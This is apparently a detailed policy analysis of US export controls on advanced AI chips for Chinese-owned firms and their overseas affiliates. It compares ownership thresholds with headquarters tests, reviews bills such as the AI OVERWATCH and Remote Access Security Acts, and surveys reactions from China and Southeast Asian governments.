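An ownership threshold gives sellers certainty only if they know the percentages. Under the Affiliates Rule, a seller that knows a listed company owns part of a customer has to find out how much. If it can't, it needs a license unless an exception applies. BIS also treats a "significant" stake below half, or shared board members, as a warning sign that calls for more investigation, but it doesn't give a percentage for "significant".

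BIS responds to complaints about the extra work by saying that exporters already trace ownership for Treasury's sanctions and can buy the data from screening companies. One of those companies, Kharon, estimated that a 50 percent rule would cover thousands of additional subsidiaries, few of them on any government screening list. Kharon benefits if exporters think checking is difficult, but subsidiaries often do have names unrelated to their parent's. BIS expected only 245 more license applications a year. Both estimates could be right if most of the subsidiaries buy few controlled goods, or if sellers stop selling to them.

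BIS's argument is less convincing for a chip rule that counts every company headquartered in China. A seller checks for sanctions by comparing a customer's owners with a list of names. There is no list of all Chinese companies, so the seller would have to find out where each large corporate shareholder is headquartered. In the Osaka example, it would need to investigate the Beijing and Shenzhen companies as well as the holding company. Under the headquarters test, it can stop once it knows who controls the holding company and where that company is run. A threshold would make the law clearer but would often require the seller to gather more facts.

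A company's ownership percentages can also change whenever it raises money, and they usually change more often than its headquarters. A startup might be 52 percent Chinese-owned when it orders servers and 48 percent when they arrive, so the seller would have to check again before shipping.

### Ease of restructuring

Critics of an ownership threshold point out that a company can avoid it by selling a small stake. In the Osaka example, the Shenzhen company could sell 6 percent of the holding company to the founder. The Chinese shareholders would then own 49 percent between them, and under Treasury's method the holding company would no longer count as restricted.

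They could even buy the Japanese bank's 40 percent of the data center company afterward. Their indirect 29.4 percent (49 percent of 60 percent) plus the direct 40 percent would entitle them to 69.4 percent of its profits. Treasury's method would still not cover the data center company, because the method disregards the holding company's entire 60 percent stake and counts only the direct 40 percent. BIS hasn't explicitly adopted this part of Treasury's approach, but Davis Polk thinks it probably would.

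A rule could close this gap by multiplying the stakes along each ownership chain and adding the results, but that would create another gap. A Chinese company with 60 percent of a holding company that owned 60 percent of a data center company would have an indirect stake of only 36 percent, even though it could outvote all the other owners at both levels. To cover both structures, BIS would have to apply both methods and require a license if either produced a stake of 50 percent or more.

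A 25 percent threshold is harder to avoid than a 50 percent one, because the Chinese shareholders would have to give up much more of the profits to get below it. BIS first set the Affiliates Rule's threshold at 50 percent because exporters already used that figure for sanctions, and it noted that it could still list affiliates below the threshold by name. It also asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

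Companies can avoid the headquarters test too, by moving their management. That would be very disruptive for Alibaba, but a startup could do it and keep all its Chinese shareholders. An ownership threshold would still cover the startup if Chinese companies owned at least half of it. If individual founders in China owned that share instead, the threshold would cover the startup only if the rule counted people as well as companies.

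### Harmless companies

All of these tests can cover companies that pose little risk. The headquarters test covers the Tokyo office of a Chinese weather forecaster. A 50 percent rule would cover that office and the Osaka company, whose two Chinese investors together have only 11 percent of the votes in its parent and might never have met. A 25 percent rule would cover many more companies with passive Chinese investors, and might lead startups in Singapore or Japan to refuse Chinese money.

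Defenders of a threshold can reply that large investors sometimes have influence beyond their votes, and that a license requirement isn't a ban. But BIS presumes denial for Chinese-owned buyers abroad, so a license requirement usually works much like a ban. A broader test would be easier to defend if BIS reviewed companies with only minority Chinese ownership case by case.

The Affiliates Rule lets a subsidiary ask BIS to exclude it from its owner's listing, so a harmless company has a way to avoid the restrictions. However, the government committee that decides must agree unanimously to exclude a company, though it needs only a majority to add one to the list. BIS also gave joint ventures with American or allied partners about two months before the rule applied to them, which would have helped them finish existing deals but wasn't a permanent exemption.

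### Control without ownership

The biggest weakness of a 50 percent rule is that a Chinese company can control another without owning half of it. It might hold 20 percent of the shares but have ones that carry extra votes, or have a contract that lets it choose the managers. Many Chinese internet companies have long used contracts to run businesses in China that their foreign-registered parent companies aren't allowed to own.

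BIS left control out of the Affiliates Rule for practical reasons, as Treasury had before it, according to Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls*. That is reasonable for a check that sellers must make themselves. In an investment review, the government can demand contracts, question the investors and spend months on a single deal. A server maker can ask its customer for the same documents, but it can't force anyone to hand them over and may never learn about an unwritten agreement.

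Sellers have the same problem identifying a customer's ultimate parent under the headquarters test. A threshold would at least give them a clear answer when Chinese companies own half or more of the shares. The government is better placed to investigate other cases, and it can use the Entity List if ownership is hard to prove.

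## What tighter headquarters-based controls are proposed, and would they work?

The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would write the headquarters test into law, so BIS could no longer drop it on its own. But this would change little for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, because BIS already presumes denial when a seller applies for a license to supply one. Proposals to restrict who uses the chips could have more effect, since nearly all the computing power that Chinese companies are known to have obtained abroad is rented.

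| Bill | What it would add | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | A ban on selling the most powerful chips to China, and notice to Congress of other licenses | Cleared for the annual defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips | Cleared for the defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment | Cleared for the defense bill |
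| Remote Access Security Act | Direct authority over remote use | Passed by the House, pending in the Senate |
| Cloud Security Act | Identity checks by American cloud companies | Introduced in June |
| ADVERSARIES Act | A review of sales to listed companies' US affiliates | Introduced by August |

The three bills in the defense package have the best chance of becoming law. In July, lawmakers moved to include them in the package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). They pressed harder in November, after reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

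On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bills to the defense bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate of AI safety legislation that day, who put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 percent. That estimate may be too low now that Scott has agreed. President Trump could still veto the defense bill, but it funds programs he wants.

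### Putting the headquarters test into law

The House text would require BIS to impose a license requirement on shipments of the covered chips to any entity "located or headquartered in" a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. BIS has applied almost the same test since November 2023, but under its own rule, which it can change without Congress. If the test were written into a statute, only Congress could remove it.

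A statute might have prevented much of the confusion of 2025. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, blames BIS for announcing that it would stop enforcing some regulations without making clear which ones, Asia Times reports. If Congress had imposed the requirements, BIS couldn't have left sellers wondering whether they still existed. BIS could still have chosen not to pursue violations, because a law that requires licenses doesn't force an agency to investigate anyone.

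The House text also repeats the phrase "ultimate parent company". Unless Congress defines that term, a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a Japanese company would be as hard to classify as it is now.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version on April 30, 2026, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. The bill would divide chips into two groups, with the tightest restrictions on those with a TPP of 21,000 or more, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation. The same restrictions would apply to certain chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 that reach lower thresholds, such as a TPP of 4,800.

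The date matters because Nvidia has previously designed chips to fit just under US limits. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, went on sale before 2026 and could still go to China with a license, but a new chip with the same TPP might be banned.

To license a chip that isn't banned, the Commerce Department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice. It would also have to certify that the user won't support a foreign adversary's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and that the sale won't reduce America's technological lead, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). An official would find it very hard to certify this for a large cloud company with thousands of customers.

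The Malaysian subsidiary would go from a presumption of denial to either a ban or a license that is even harder to get. BIS was already refusing most license applications of this kind, so the subsidiary would lose little unless it had hoped that a later administration would relax the policy.

The final terms are uncertain because negotiators had not released the defense bill by December 4. FDD Action describes the Senate bill as putting a prohibition into law, but the version Faisal describes would bar Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months. It is also unclear whether negotiators kept the wording about parent companies. If they banned sales "to China" without it, sales to overseas affiliates would still depend on BIS's own rules.

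### Direct control of rentals

BIS currently regulates the shipment of chips to data centers that will serve Chinese customers. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let BIS also regulate remote use by adding remote access to the Export Control Reform Act alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

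This would close two gaps in the November 2026 rule. The first concerns chips that a data center already has. If Nscale kept renting its existing chips to ByteDance after the February deadline, BIS could require a license for the service itself and penalize Nscale for continuing without one, rather than only blocking it from buying more chips.

The other gap is the remote rental of chips located in the United States. The bill's definition covers controlled items wherever they are, so BIS could require a license before an engineer in Shanghai rented 1,000 B200s in California.

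However, the bill wouldn't ban anything by itself. It doesn't include a headquarters test or a minimum amount of computing power, so BIS would have to define both. The commerce secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but wouldn't need their approval.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and the Senate referred it to Scott's committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says the main reason for a companion bill in the Senate is that the 2018 act doesn't explicitly address remote access. A House Rules Committee document (2026) shows that a House member submitted the same language as an amendment in June.

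By December, Scott was calling it "unacceptable" that Chinese developers remotely used advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Faisal reports that the defense package includes McCormick-backed language on remote access, but does not say whether that language matches this bill.

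### Should small rentals need a license too?

BIS could lower the November rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP without waiting for Congress. Halving it would cut the limit from 757 H100s to 378. A cloud company could then rent 20 eight-chip B200 servers, instead of 41, to Chinese customers without its suppliers needing a license.

Lowering the threshold would reduce evasion but not stop it. If it were halved, Alibaba could still rent 1,600 B200s from ten unrelated cloud companies, compared with 3,280 now, or nearly as many as now by renting from twenty.

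Removing the threshold would close that gap in principle, but a cloud company's suppliers might then need a license because a Chinese student group rents one server for a weekend. BIS would have to process many applications involving too little computing power to train a leading model. It would be better to require cloud companies to report Chinese customers well below the threshold to BIS. BIS could then add up what each customer rents from all of them and require licenses only where the total is large.

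### Chips already installed

BIS could also end the relief that lets data center operators keep using chips supplied without a required license. It promised the relief only "until further notice", so ending it wouldn't require a new law.

The threat of losing the chips would deter companies from buying them when the rules are unclear. But ending the relief could also punish a Malaysian data center operator that didn't know its tenant's parent was Chinese. An operator forced to choose between switching off expensive servers and hiding them might well hide them. BIS could instead keep the relief only for operators that report the chips, their owner and their users. It would then learn how many chips Chinese subsidiaries had bought.

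Neither version would affect most of the reported clusters. Independent cloud companies generally bought those chips legally, so they never needed the relief.

### Chinese-owned buyers inside the United States

An export license requirement, whether in a statute or a regulation, wouldn't stop RiCloud AI from buying B300s for a data center in San Jose. To block such purchases, Congress would have to give the government authority over certain domestic sales, and the ADVERSARIES Act would only start to examine that option. It would give BIS 90 days to start reviewing whether US affiliates of companies on the Entity List or Military End-User List can get products that their foreign parents can't, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). BIS would also have to recommend changes to the law.

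Inspur is on the Entity List, and its Californian subsidiary Aivres buys Nvidia's best chips, which already answers the review's main question. The review could still be useful if it established how many such companies exist and what they do with the chips. It would miss RiCloud AI unless that company's parent were on one of the two lists.

In June 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill on renting chips in the United States. It would make American cloud companies check whether certain foreign customers are using US data centers to train AI models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026).

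IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) calls the bill the Cloud Security Act and describes reporting to the Commerce Department as voluntary. Both accounts could be right if a company must identify its customers but can choose whether to report them. The identity checks would help BIS only if companies reported what they found, and a cloud company has little reason to report a customer that pays well.

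### Selling only to trusted companies

Most of these proposals list the buyers who need a license. BIS tried the opposite approach with the AI Diffusion Rule and its 18 favored places, listing the buyers who don't need one.

That approach deals much better with hidden parent companies, because buyers have to prove who owns them. But honest companies in India or Switzerland would also have to prove their ownership, and many governments would resent that.

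The Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act contains a milder version. The Commerce Department could designate a company as a "Trusted United States Person", according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. Owners tied to countries of concern could hold at most 10 percent of the company, and it would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. In return, it could send chips it owned and controlled to its own sites in most countries without some of the usual licenses.

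This would help American cloud companies more than it would hurt Chinese ones. A Japanese company with a hidden Chinese parent wouldn't qualify as trusted, but it could still buy chips in Japan without a license because the bill doesn't require trusted status for every sale. The November rule already exempts American-owned buyers in Malaysia and the other four countries from the destination requirement, so the main gain might come in places such as the United Arab Emirates, where every buyer still needs a license.

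### Does it matter where the computing power is?

Supporters of controls based on where a company is headquartered argue that computing power helps a developer wherever the chips are, that a parent company can direct its affiliates, and that denying chips to both parent and affiliates slows Chinese AI.

The claim about location is right for training, since a developer can train a model in Johor and copy it to Beijing.

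The location of the chips still affects how well they can be controlled after the sale. A cloud company in Johor can cut off a Chinese customer, and Malaysia can let American inspectors in. Neither is possible once the chips are in Shanghai. Chips abroad are therefore less secure for China than chips at home, although the United States can't take back a model already trained on them.

This makes it hard to defend BIS's January 2026 policy, which is stricter on H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia than for its parent in Shanghai, even though the United States has more influence over what happens to chips in Malaysia.

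### Can a parent direct its affiliate?

A parent that owns all of a subsidiary can appoint its directors, set its budget and decide who uses its servers. If ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary owned 10,000 B200s, ByteDance's researchers in Beijing could use them whenever the parent allowed it. Promises by the subsidiary's managers to keep the chips for TikTok would offer little protection, since the parent could replace the managers.

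The claim that Chinese parent companies can direct their overseas affiliates is weaker when the parent owns a smaller share. A Chinese company with 20 percent of a Korean data center may have no say in who uses it. Even a parent that can direct an affiliate, such as a Chinese weather forecaster with a Tokyo office, won't necessarily use it for anything harmful.

A larger problem for the argument is that a Chinese company can get computing power without controlling the company that owns the chips. Tencent, for example, can pay Datasection for computing power without appointing its directors. A headquarters test for chip buyers therefore works well only alongside a similar test for their customers, which BIS added in November 2026.

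### Does denial slow Chinese developers?

The best numerical evidence concerns the chips that China would use instead. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027, according to Senate testimony by Feith (2026), who supports the controls. Huawei's recent Ascend 950PR still lags Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. On Feith's figures, a developer that lost access to 1,000 of Nvidia's leading chips would need 5,000 to 8,000 of Huawei's best to replace them, or 17,000 if the gap grows to 17 times. It would also need more electricity and more connections between chips, which waste some of the added computing power.

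Z.AI's delays and Moonshot's warning since the November rule point the same way, but two companies over a few weeks is a small sample.

An advantage in chips also doesn't produce a proportional advantage in models. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, trained V3 with relatively little computing power. Denying Chinese developers chips makes each experiment slower or more expensive, but it doesn't remove their knowledge or talent. It is more likely to delay them by months than to stop them.

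The delay also depends on closing off other sources of chips. If a company can replace a lost lease in Malaysia with smuggled servers at home, the control has cost it money without reducing its computing power much. The Chip Security Act is partly meant to curb smuggling, and the MATCH Act would make it harder for Chinese factories to supply replacement chips.

A long public debate in Congress gives Chinese AI companies time to rent more Nvidia chips abroad before new controls take effect. The Korea Times reported that they were trying to do this in November, before BIS announced its rule, because they expected Washington to tighten access.

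### Lost sales

Nvidia has the most to lose, and it has opposed several of these measures. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill. Faisal writes that Nvidia helped strip a similar measure from the previous year's bill. At the December hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his legislation, and asked Huang why he now seemed to support it.

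Huang acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in its latest reported quarter, according to Faisal. That figure leaves out the chips that other companies buy abroad and rent to Chinese customers, so it is a poor measure of what a headquarters test costs. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or canceled since the November rule. If chips made up about two-thirds of that business, as in Datasection's Osaka contract, the hardware would be worth roughly $8.4 billion.

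Nvidia wouldn't lose all of that. Cloud companies had already bought some of the chips, and others can rent the capacity to someone else, as Nscale told its investors it could. While demand for Nvidia's best chips exceeds supply, a chip that doesn't serve Tencent will probably serve another customer. Nvidia would lose more if demand weakened, since it would then have fewer other customers.

### More business for Huawei?

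Critics also argue that the controls push customers toward Huawei. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are already moving part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. Every large order funds Huawei's research and gives engineers a reason to write software for its chips, which makes it easier for the next customer to switch.

Huawei's production capacity limits the effect in the short term. If the company already sells nearly every advanced chip it produces, another order from ByteDance raises the price or lengthens the wait without increasing supply. Beijing is also pressing its companies to buy Chinese chips, so some of the switch would happen even without tighter US controls.

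The objection is stronger over five or ten years, because steady orders help pay for new factories. It might also be stronger outside China, where a Chinese cloud company that can't install Nvidia chips in Johor could install Huawei's and introduce them to local customers. No one has a good estimate of how large this effect would be. The Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act would require a report on whether access to American chips changes how many chips China makes, according to PolicyRisk. It would make sense to have those findings before making a ban permanent.

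### What would Washington stop seeing?

A Chinese developer that rents from a British or American cloud company leaves contracts, payments and usage records that investigators may be able to get. If it moves to a Huawei cluster in China or to a data center behind several front companies, the United States knows less about what it is doing.

Supporters can fairly reply that Washington wasn't seeing much before. In August 2026, BIS was still trying to work out who rented what. The objection is a good reason to prefer licenses and reports to a complete ban. Under case-by-case review, a cloud company has to name its Chinese customer to keep serving it. If BIS refuses every application, companies will stop applying and BIS won't learn who their customers are.

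Tracking the location of chips would fill only part of the gap. On November 30, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. If the software shows that a server is still in Johor, that helps rule out smuggling, but location data alone doesn't show who is using the server or whether its owner has a Chinese parent.

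### How easily could companies restructure?

A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times predicted that companies would respond to the May 2026 guidance by using more intermediaries, financial arrangements that obscure who is buying, research partnerships abroad and cloud contracts. The commentator pointed out that a chain of companies can run through several countries, whose governments don't have to help Washington trace it.

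Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, has similar doubts about enforcement. In August 2025 he said that the Commerce Department lacked the resources to track chips around the world and that enforcement would be "spotty" (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia and AMD's 'special treatment' from Trump*). He wasn't arguing against headquarters-based rules, and called Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers a "gaping loophole" that he saw no sign the department was preparing to close. BIS tried to close it 15 months later, but his point about resources still applies.

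McGuire supports strict controls and is just as worried about intermediaries. He argues there is no point in restricting AI chips or chipmaking tools if Chinese companies can have chips made at TSMC and use companies in other countries to receive them. That goes too far, since partial controls can still raise costs and cause delays. But a test based on the buyer's parent company is only as reliable as the checks on the buyer's identity.

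The test is likely to work better for large training clusters, where it matters more, than for small purchases. A startup can hide the ownership of one server fairly easily, but a cluster of 10,000 Blackwells needs hundreds of millions of dollars, a large power connection and a supplier willing to deliver. Lenders and landlords ask questions about the buyer, and many people know the answers, so ownership is harder to hide.

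Two modest bills in the same package as the ADVERSARIES Act would help with enforcement. One would extend the time limit for cases under the Export Control Reform Act from five years to ten. If a server maker knowingly supplied a hidden Chinese subsidiary in July 2025, the government might have until 2035 to bring a case, if the extension covers earlier sales. The other would let BIS recruit up to 25 specialists at a time from outside the civil service. BIS has to trace companies across dozens of countries, so these specialists might help as much as another license requirement would.

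### Harm to ordinary business

A headquarters test applies to a bank, a carmaker or a game studio in the same way as to a company that works with the Chinese army. BIS argues that China's policy of military-civil fusion makes civilian companies hard to tell apart from those that work with the army. That is a reason to check Chinese companies carefully, but it doesn't show that a game studio's 16 servers in Tokyo are dangerous. BIS could conduct case-by-case reviews of small orders for an affiliate's own ordinary business, as it already does for large rentals under the November rule.

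The new license requirements also burden companies with no Chinese owners, such as Malaysian cloud companies that serve only local customers but whose suppliers now need licenses. BIS justifies this by the risk of diversion, but *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for its choice of five countries. BIS also did not show how much diversion the new licenses would prevent beyond what better enforcement of the old rules would.

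Such costs can also weaken enforcement. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Gordon that export controls need many countries to take part, and that unwilling governments put little effort into making their companies comply. The United States can impose a headquarters test on its own because the EAR apply to the chips wherever they are. But it often needs the local government's help to find out who runs a company in Johor or Osaka, and that government's own companies are losing business because of the rule.

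## How have China, host countries and companies responded?

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November 2026 rule but didn't name any. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia have mostly responded by promising to comply, studying the effects or asking Washington for details. Some shipments, loans and leases have already stopped. It is too early to know how much of the region's data center boom will survive, partly because cloud companies already serving large Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

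China's Commerce Ministry criticized the May 2026 guidance in June. Host governments had little to respond to, because the guidance didn't affect locally owned buyers.

### China's threat of countermeasures

On November 17, a ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls and departing from a consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The spokesperson asked Washington to return to consultation, but said China would take countermeasures if the US side were to "insist on going its own way". The same day, the Foreign Ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China usually uses the term "long-arm jurisdiction" to criticize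 US laws that apply to deals in other countries.

BIS announced the rule as President Trump was about to leave for talks with Xi Jinping at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. A deadline in the two countries' minerals deal was also approaching, according to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026). China therefore had good reason to keep its threat of countermeasures vague. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the countermeasures depend on whether Washington enforces the rule. Chinese negotiators could reasonably hope the rule was open to bargaining, since the United States had suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of the 2025 trade deal.

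China could use several laws in response. Under blocking rules from 2021, the Commerce Ministry can order Chinese companies not to comply with a foreign law that unjustifiably restricts their normal business with third countries. The ministry's November statement, which complained of interference in trade between Chinese companies and "those of other countries", closely fits those rules. But such an order would do little for ByteDance, because the companies that need US licenses are its cloud providers and their suppliers. ByteDance might be able to sue a provider in a Chinese court for cutting it off, but that would worry only a provider with business or assets in China.

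China can also bar foreign companies from trading with or investing in the country by putting them on its Unreliable Entity List, or freeze their assets under its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Nvidia would be an obvious target, but Chinese developers still want its chips.

Rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts, give China more leverage. In October 2025, it announced controls on foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths make up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Exporters would have needed case-by-case approval if the materials were for making the most advanced chips. China suspended these controls under the 2025 trade deal. Reviving them could hurt chipmakers around the world, including those that supply Chinese companies.

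### What Washington could do to host countries

Host governments have a strong reason to cooperate, because BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions or more license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or to lower their status in the export control system.

Countries with a higher status under US export rules qualify for more license exceptions. Singapore is in Country Group A:6, one of the groups for close partners, so it could lose a status that Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia don't have. Import restrictions could be more damaging for Malaysia and Thailand, which sell large amounts of electronics to the United States.

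### Singapore asks for "trusted access"

In its first response, Singapore defended its reputation but did not promise to enforce other countries' laws. A government spokesperson wrote on November 16 that Singapore does "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get around those laws, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026).

Singapore can act if someone breaks its own laws. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would receive the servers. A fraud charge wouldn't work against a cloud company that openly rents chips to ByteDance, because the company hasn't deceived anyone.

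Two Singapore ministries said in a joint statement on November 17 that they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and US authorities (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). Josephine Teo, the digital minister, is seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026). That could mean easier access for companies that the US government has already checked, similar to the exemption for American-owned buyers.

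Teo also said the two governments had agreed to keep communicating about investigations involving Megaspeed and the American server maker Supermicro. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) describes these as fraud investigations.

### Malaysia tells data centers to comply

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved data center and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). These made up 35.2 percent of all investment it approved in that period, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Only 55 of its 117 approved data centers were operating in November, and many of the other 62 will need chips and loans.

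On November 18, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data center operators should comply with the rule. He planned to ask Washington how the licenses would work and what the restrictions meant for services to third parties. He also wanted proof of any wrongdoing. Malaysia had received no evidence that data center tenants had illegally reexported chips, and Johari said "we cannot simply accuse." The next day, a deputy minister announced a review of AI chip shipments, with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

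After BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, Malaysia's government said on November 24 that its investment agency would advise data centers not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services (Tan 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). This is only advice, but it goes further than the US listing, which doesn't generally stop a landlord from renting a building to a listed company.

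The advice could affect Alibaba. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. If YTL asked Speedmatrix to leave, it would have to move its servers to another building, and other landlords would have received the same advice. Selling the servers to a company without a US parent would require a US license.

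Malaysia's trade ministry also corrected BIS's listing of PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia. The ministry said the company was not Malaysian and didn't operate or rent a data center in the country. Tan identifies it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Because of the mistake, an Indonesian supplier that searched the list by country could miss the company.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from the country or send them through it, and to notify the government at least 30 days in advance. This helps against smuggling, but doesn't cover a Chinese company using chips that stay in Johor.

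### Thailand expects little damage, but its researchers are less sure

Narit Therdsteerasukdi, head of Thailand's Board of Investment, said on November 18 that the rule was unlikely to affect investment. According to Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026), his main reasons were that the biggest digital investors in Thailand are American companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business AWS, and that Thailand's main competitors in Southeast Asia face the same requirement.

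The first reason is fairly convincing because American-owned data centers can use the exemption. The second doesn't account for competitors outside the list. For example, Aolani, the Singapore company that reportedly planned ByteDance's Malaysian cluster, also intends to install chips in the Philippines, which isn't one of the five countries.

Thailand's commerce minister, Suphajee Suthumpun, suggested that the effect might be small because few of the country's imported chips come from the United States. Bangkokbiznews quotes her as saying the share is 0.7 percent, but gives 6 to 7 percent elsewhere in the article. Neither figure is a good measure of Thailand's exposure, because the US rules also apply to Nvidia chips made in Taiwan and shipped directly to Thailand. Suphajee acknowledged that import figures weren't enough to judge the effect, since the measures also cover renting chips and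 serving customers in other countries.

Thailand's Finance Ministry thought companies might wait somewhat longer for chips but saw no reason to panic, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026). Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reports that the central bank forecast a limited impact, subject to conditions.

The Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), a think tank, was more worried. Its study, which Bangkokbiznews covered on December 4, looked at 42 data center projects that the Board of Investment approved between 2024 and 2026. Together they are worth more than 750 billion baht (over $20 billion).

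TDRI considers projects with Chinese parent companies the most exposed, because BIS will usually refuse licenses for their chips. It first identified at least two, worth over 95 billion baht, or 12.7 percent of the total, but more detailed data from the Board of Investment showed ten. The difference shows how hard it can be to identify a parent company, even for researchers with no reason to overlook one. The 12.7 percent figure may therefore understate the investment at risk.

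Another 17 projects, worth over 322 billion baht, belong to Thai companies and their partners. TDRI expects them to get chips, but they will have to pay for license applications and customer checks. American-owned competitors only have to make sure the reports are filed, so TDRI warns that a few large American companies could come to dominate the market.

TDRI also lists Chinese retaliation through rare earths and other raw materials as a risk for Thailand. In the short term, it advises the country to develop smaller AI systems that need less expensive hardware, and not to try to build its own chip factory.

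### Indonesia and Brazil

Indonesia was still reviewing the possible effects on November 19, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). On November 27, its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, announced that the government had prepared three measures in response, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). By December 1, the United States was ready to work with Indonesia on secure AI exports, Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reports. That could eventually make licenses easier to get, but the offer doesn't change the rule.

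Several large Chinese leases in Indonesia are at risk. ByteDance and Tencent, for example, each planned to rent thousands of Blackwell chips there. If Indonesian- or British-owned cloud companies order chips for either project, their suppliers now need a license, both because the chips would go to Indonesia and because the customer is Chinese.

In Brazil, the largest known project with a Chinese customer is ByteDance's data center at the Port of Pecém. TikTok announced in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (about $38 billion) in the project. ByteDance already needed a license to install its own advanced Nvidia chips there, so the new license requirement for Brazil affects Brazilian-owned data centers more, because they could previously buy the chips without one.

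### What companies have changed so far

Nvidia temporarily stopped shipping servers to Southeast Asia while it adapted to the new rule, according to TDRI. Alfianto (2026) reports in *Indonesia Masuk Daftar Penundaan Pengiriman Chip Nvidia, Apa Penyebabnya?* that the delays affected Indonesia and three other Southeast Asian countries. Some interruption was inevitable because most shipments to buyers without an American parent began to require a license on November 19, so the delays don't show that customers had lost interest.

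Lenders had become cautious before BIS announced the rule. Banking executives said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers in Malaysia had come to a halt, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, published on November 13. Lenders were probably reacting to the smuggling investigations and the expectation of new controls.

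Investors also reacted quickly. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian contractor that builds electrical infrastructure for data centers, fell by as much as 19.35 percent during trading on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

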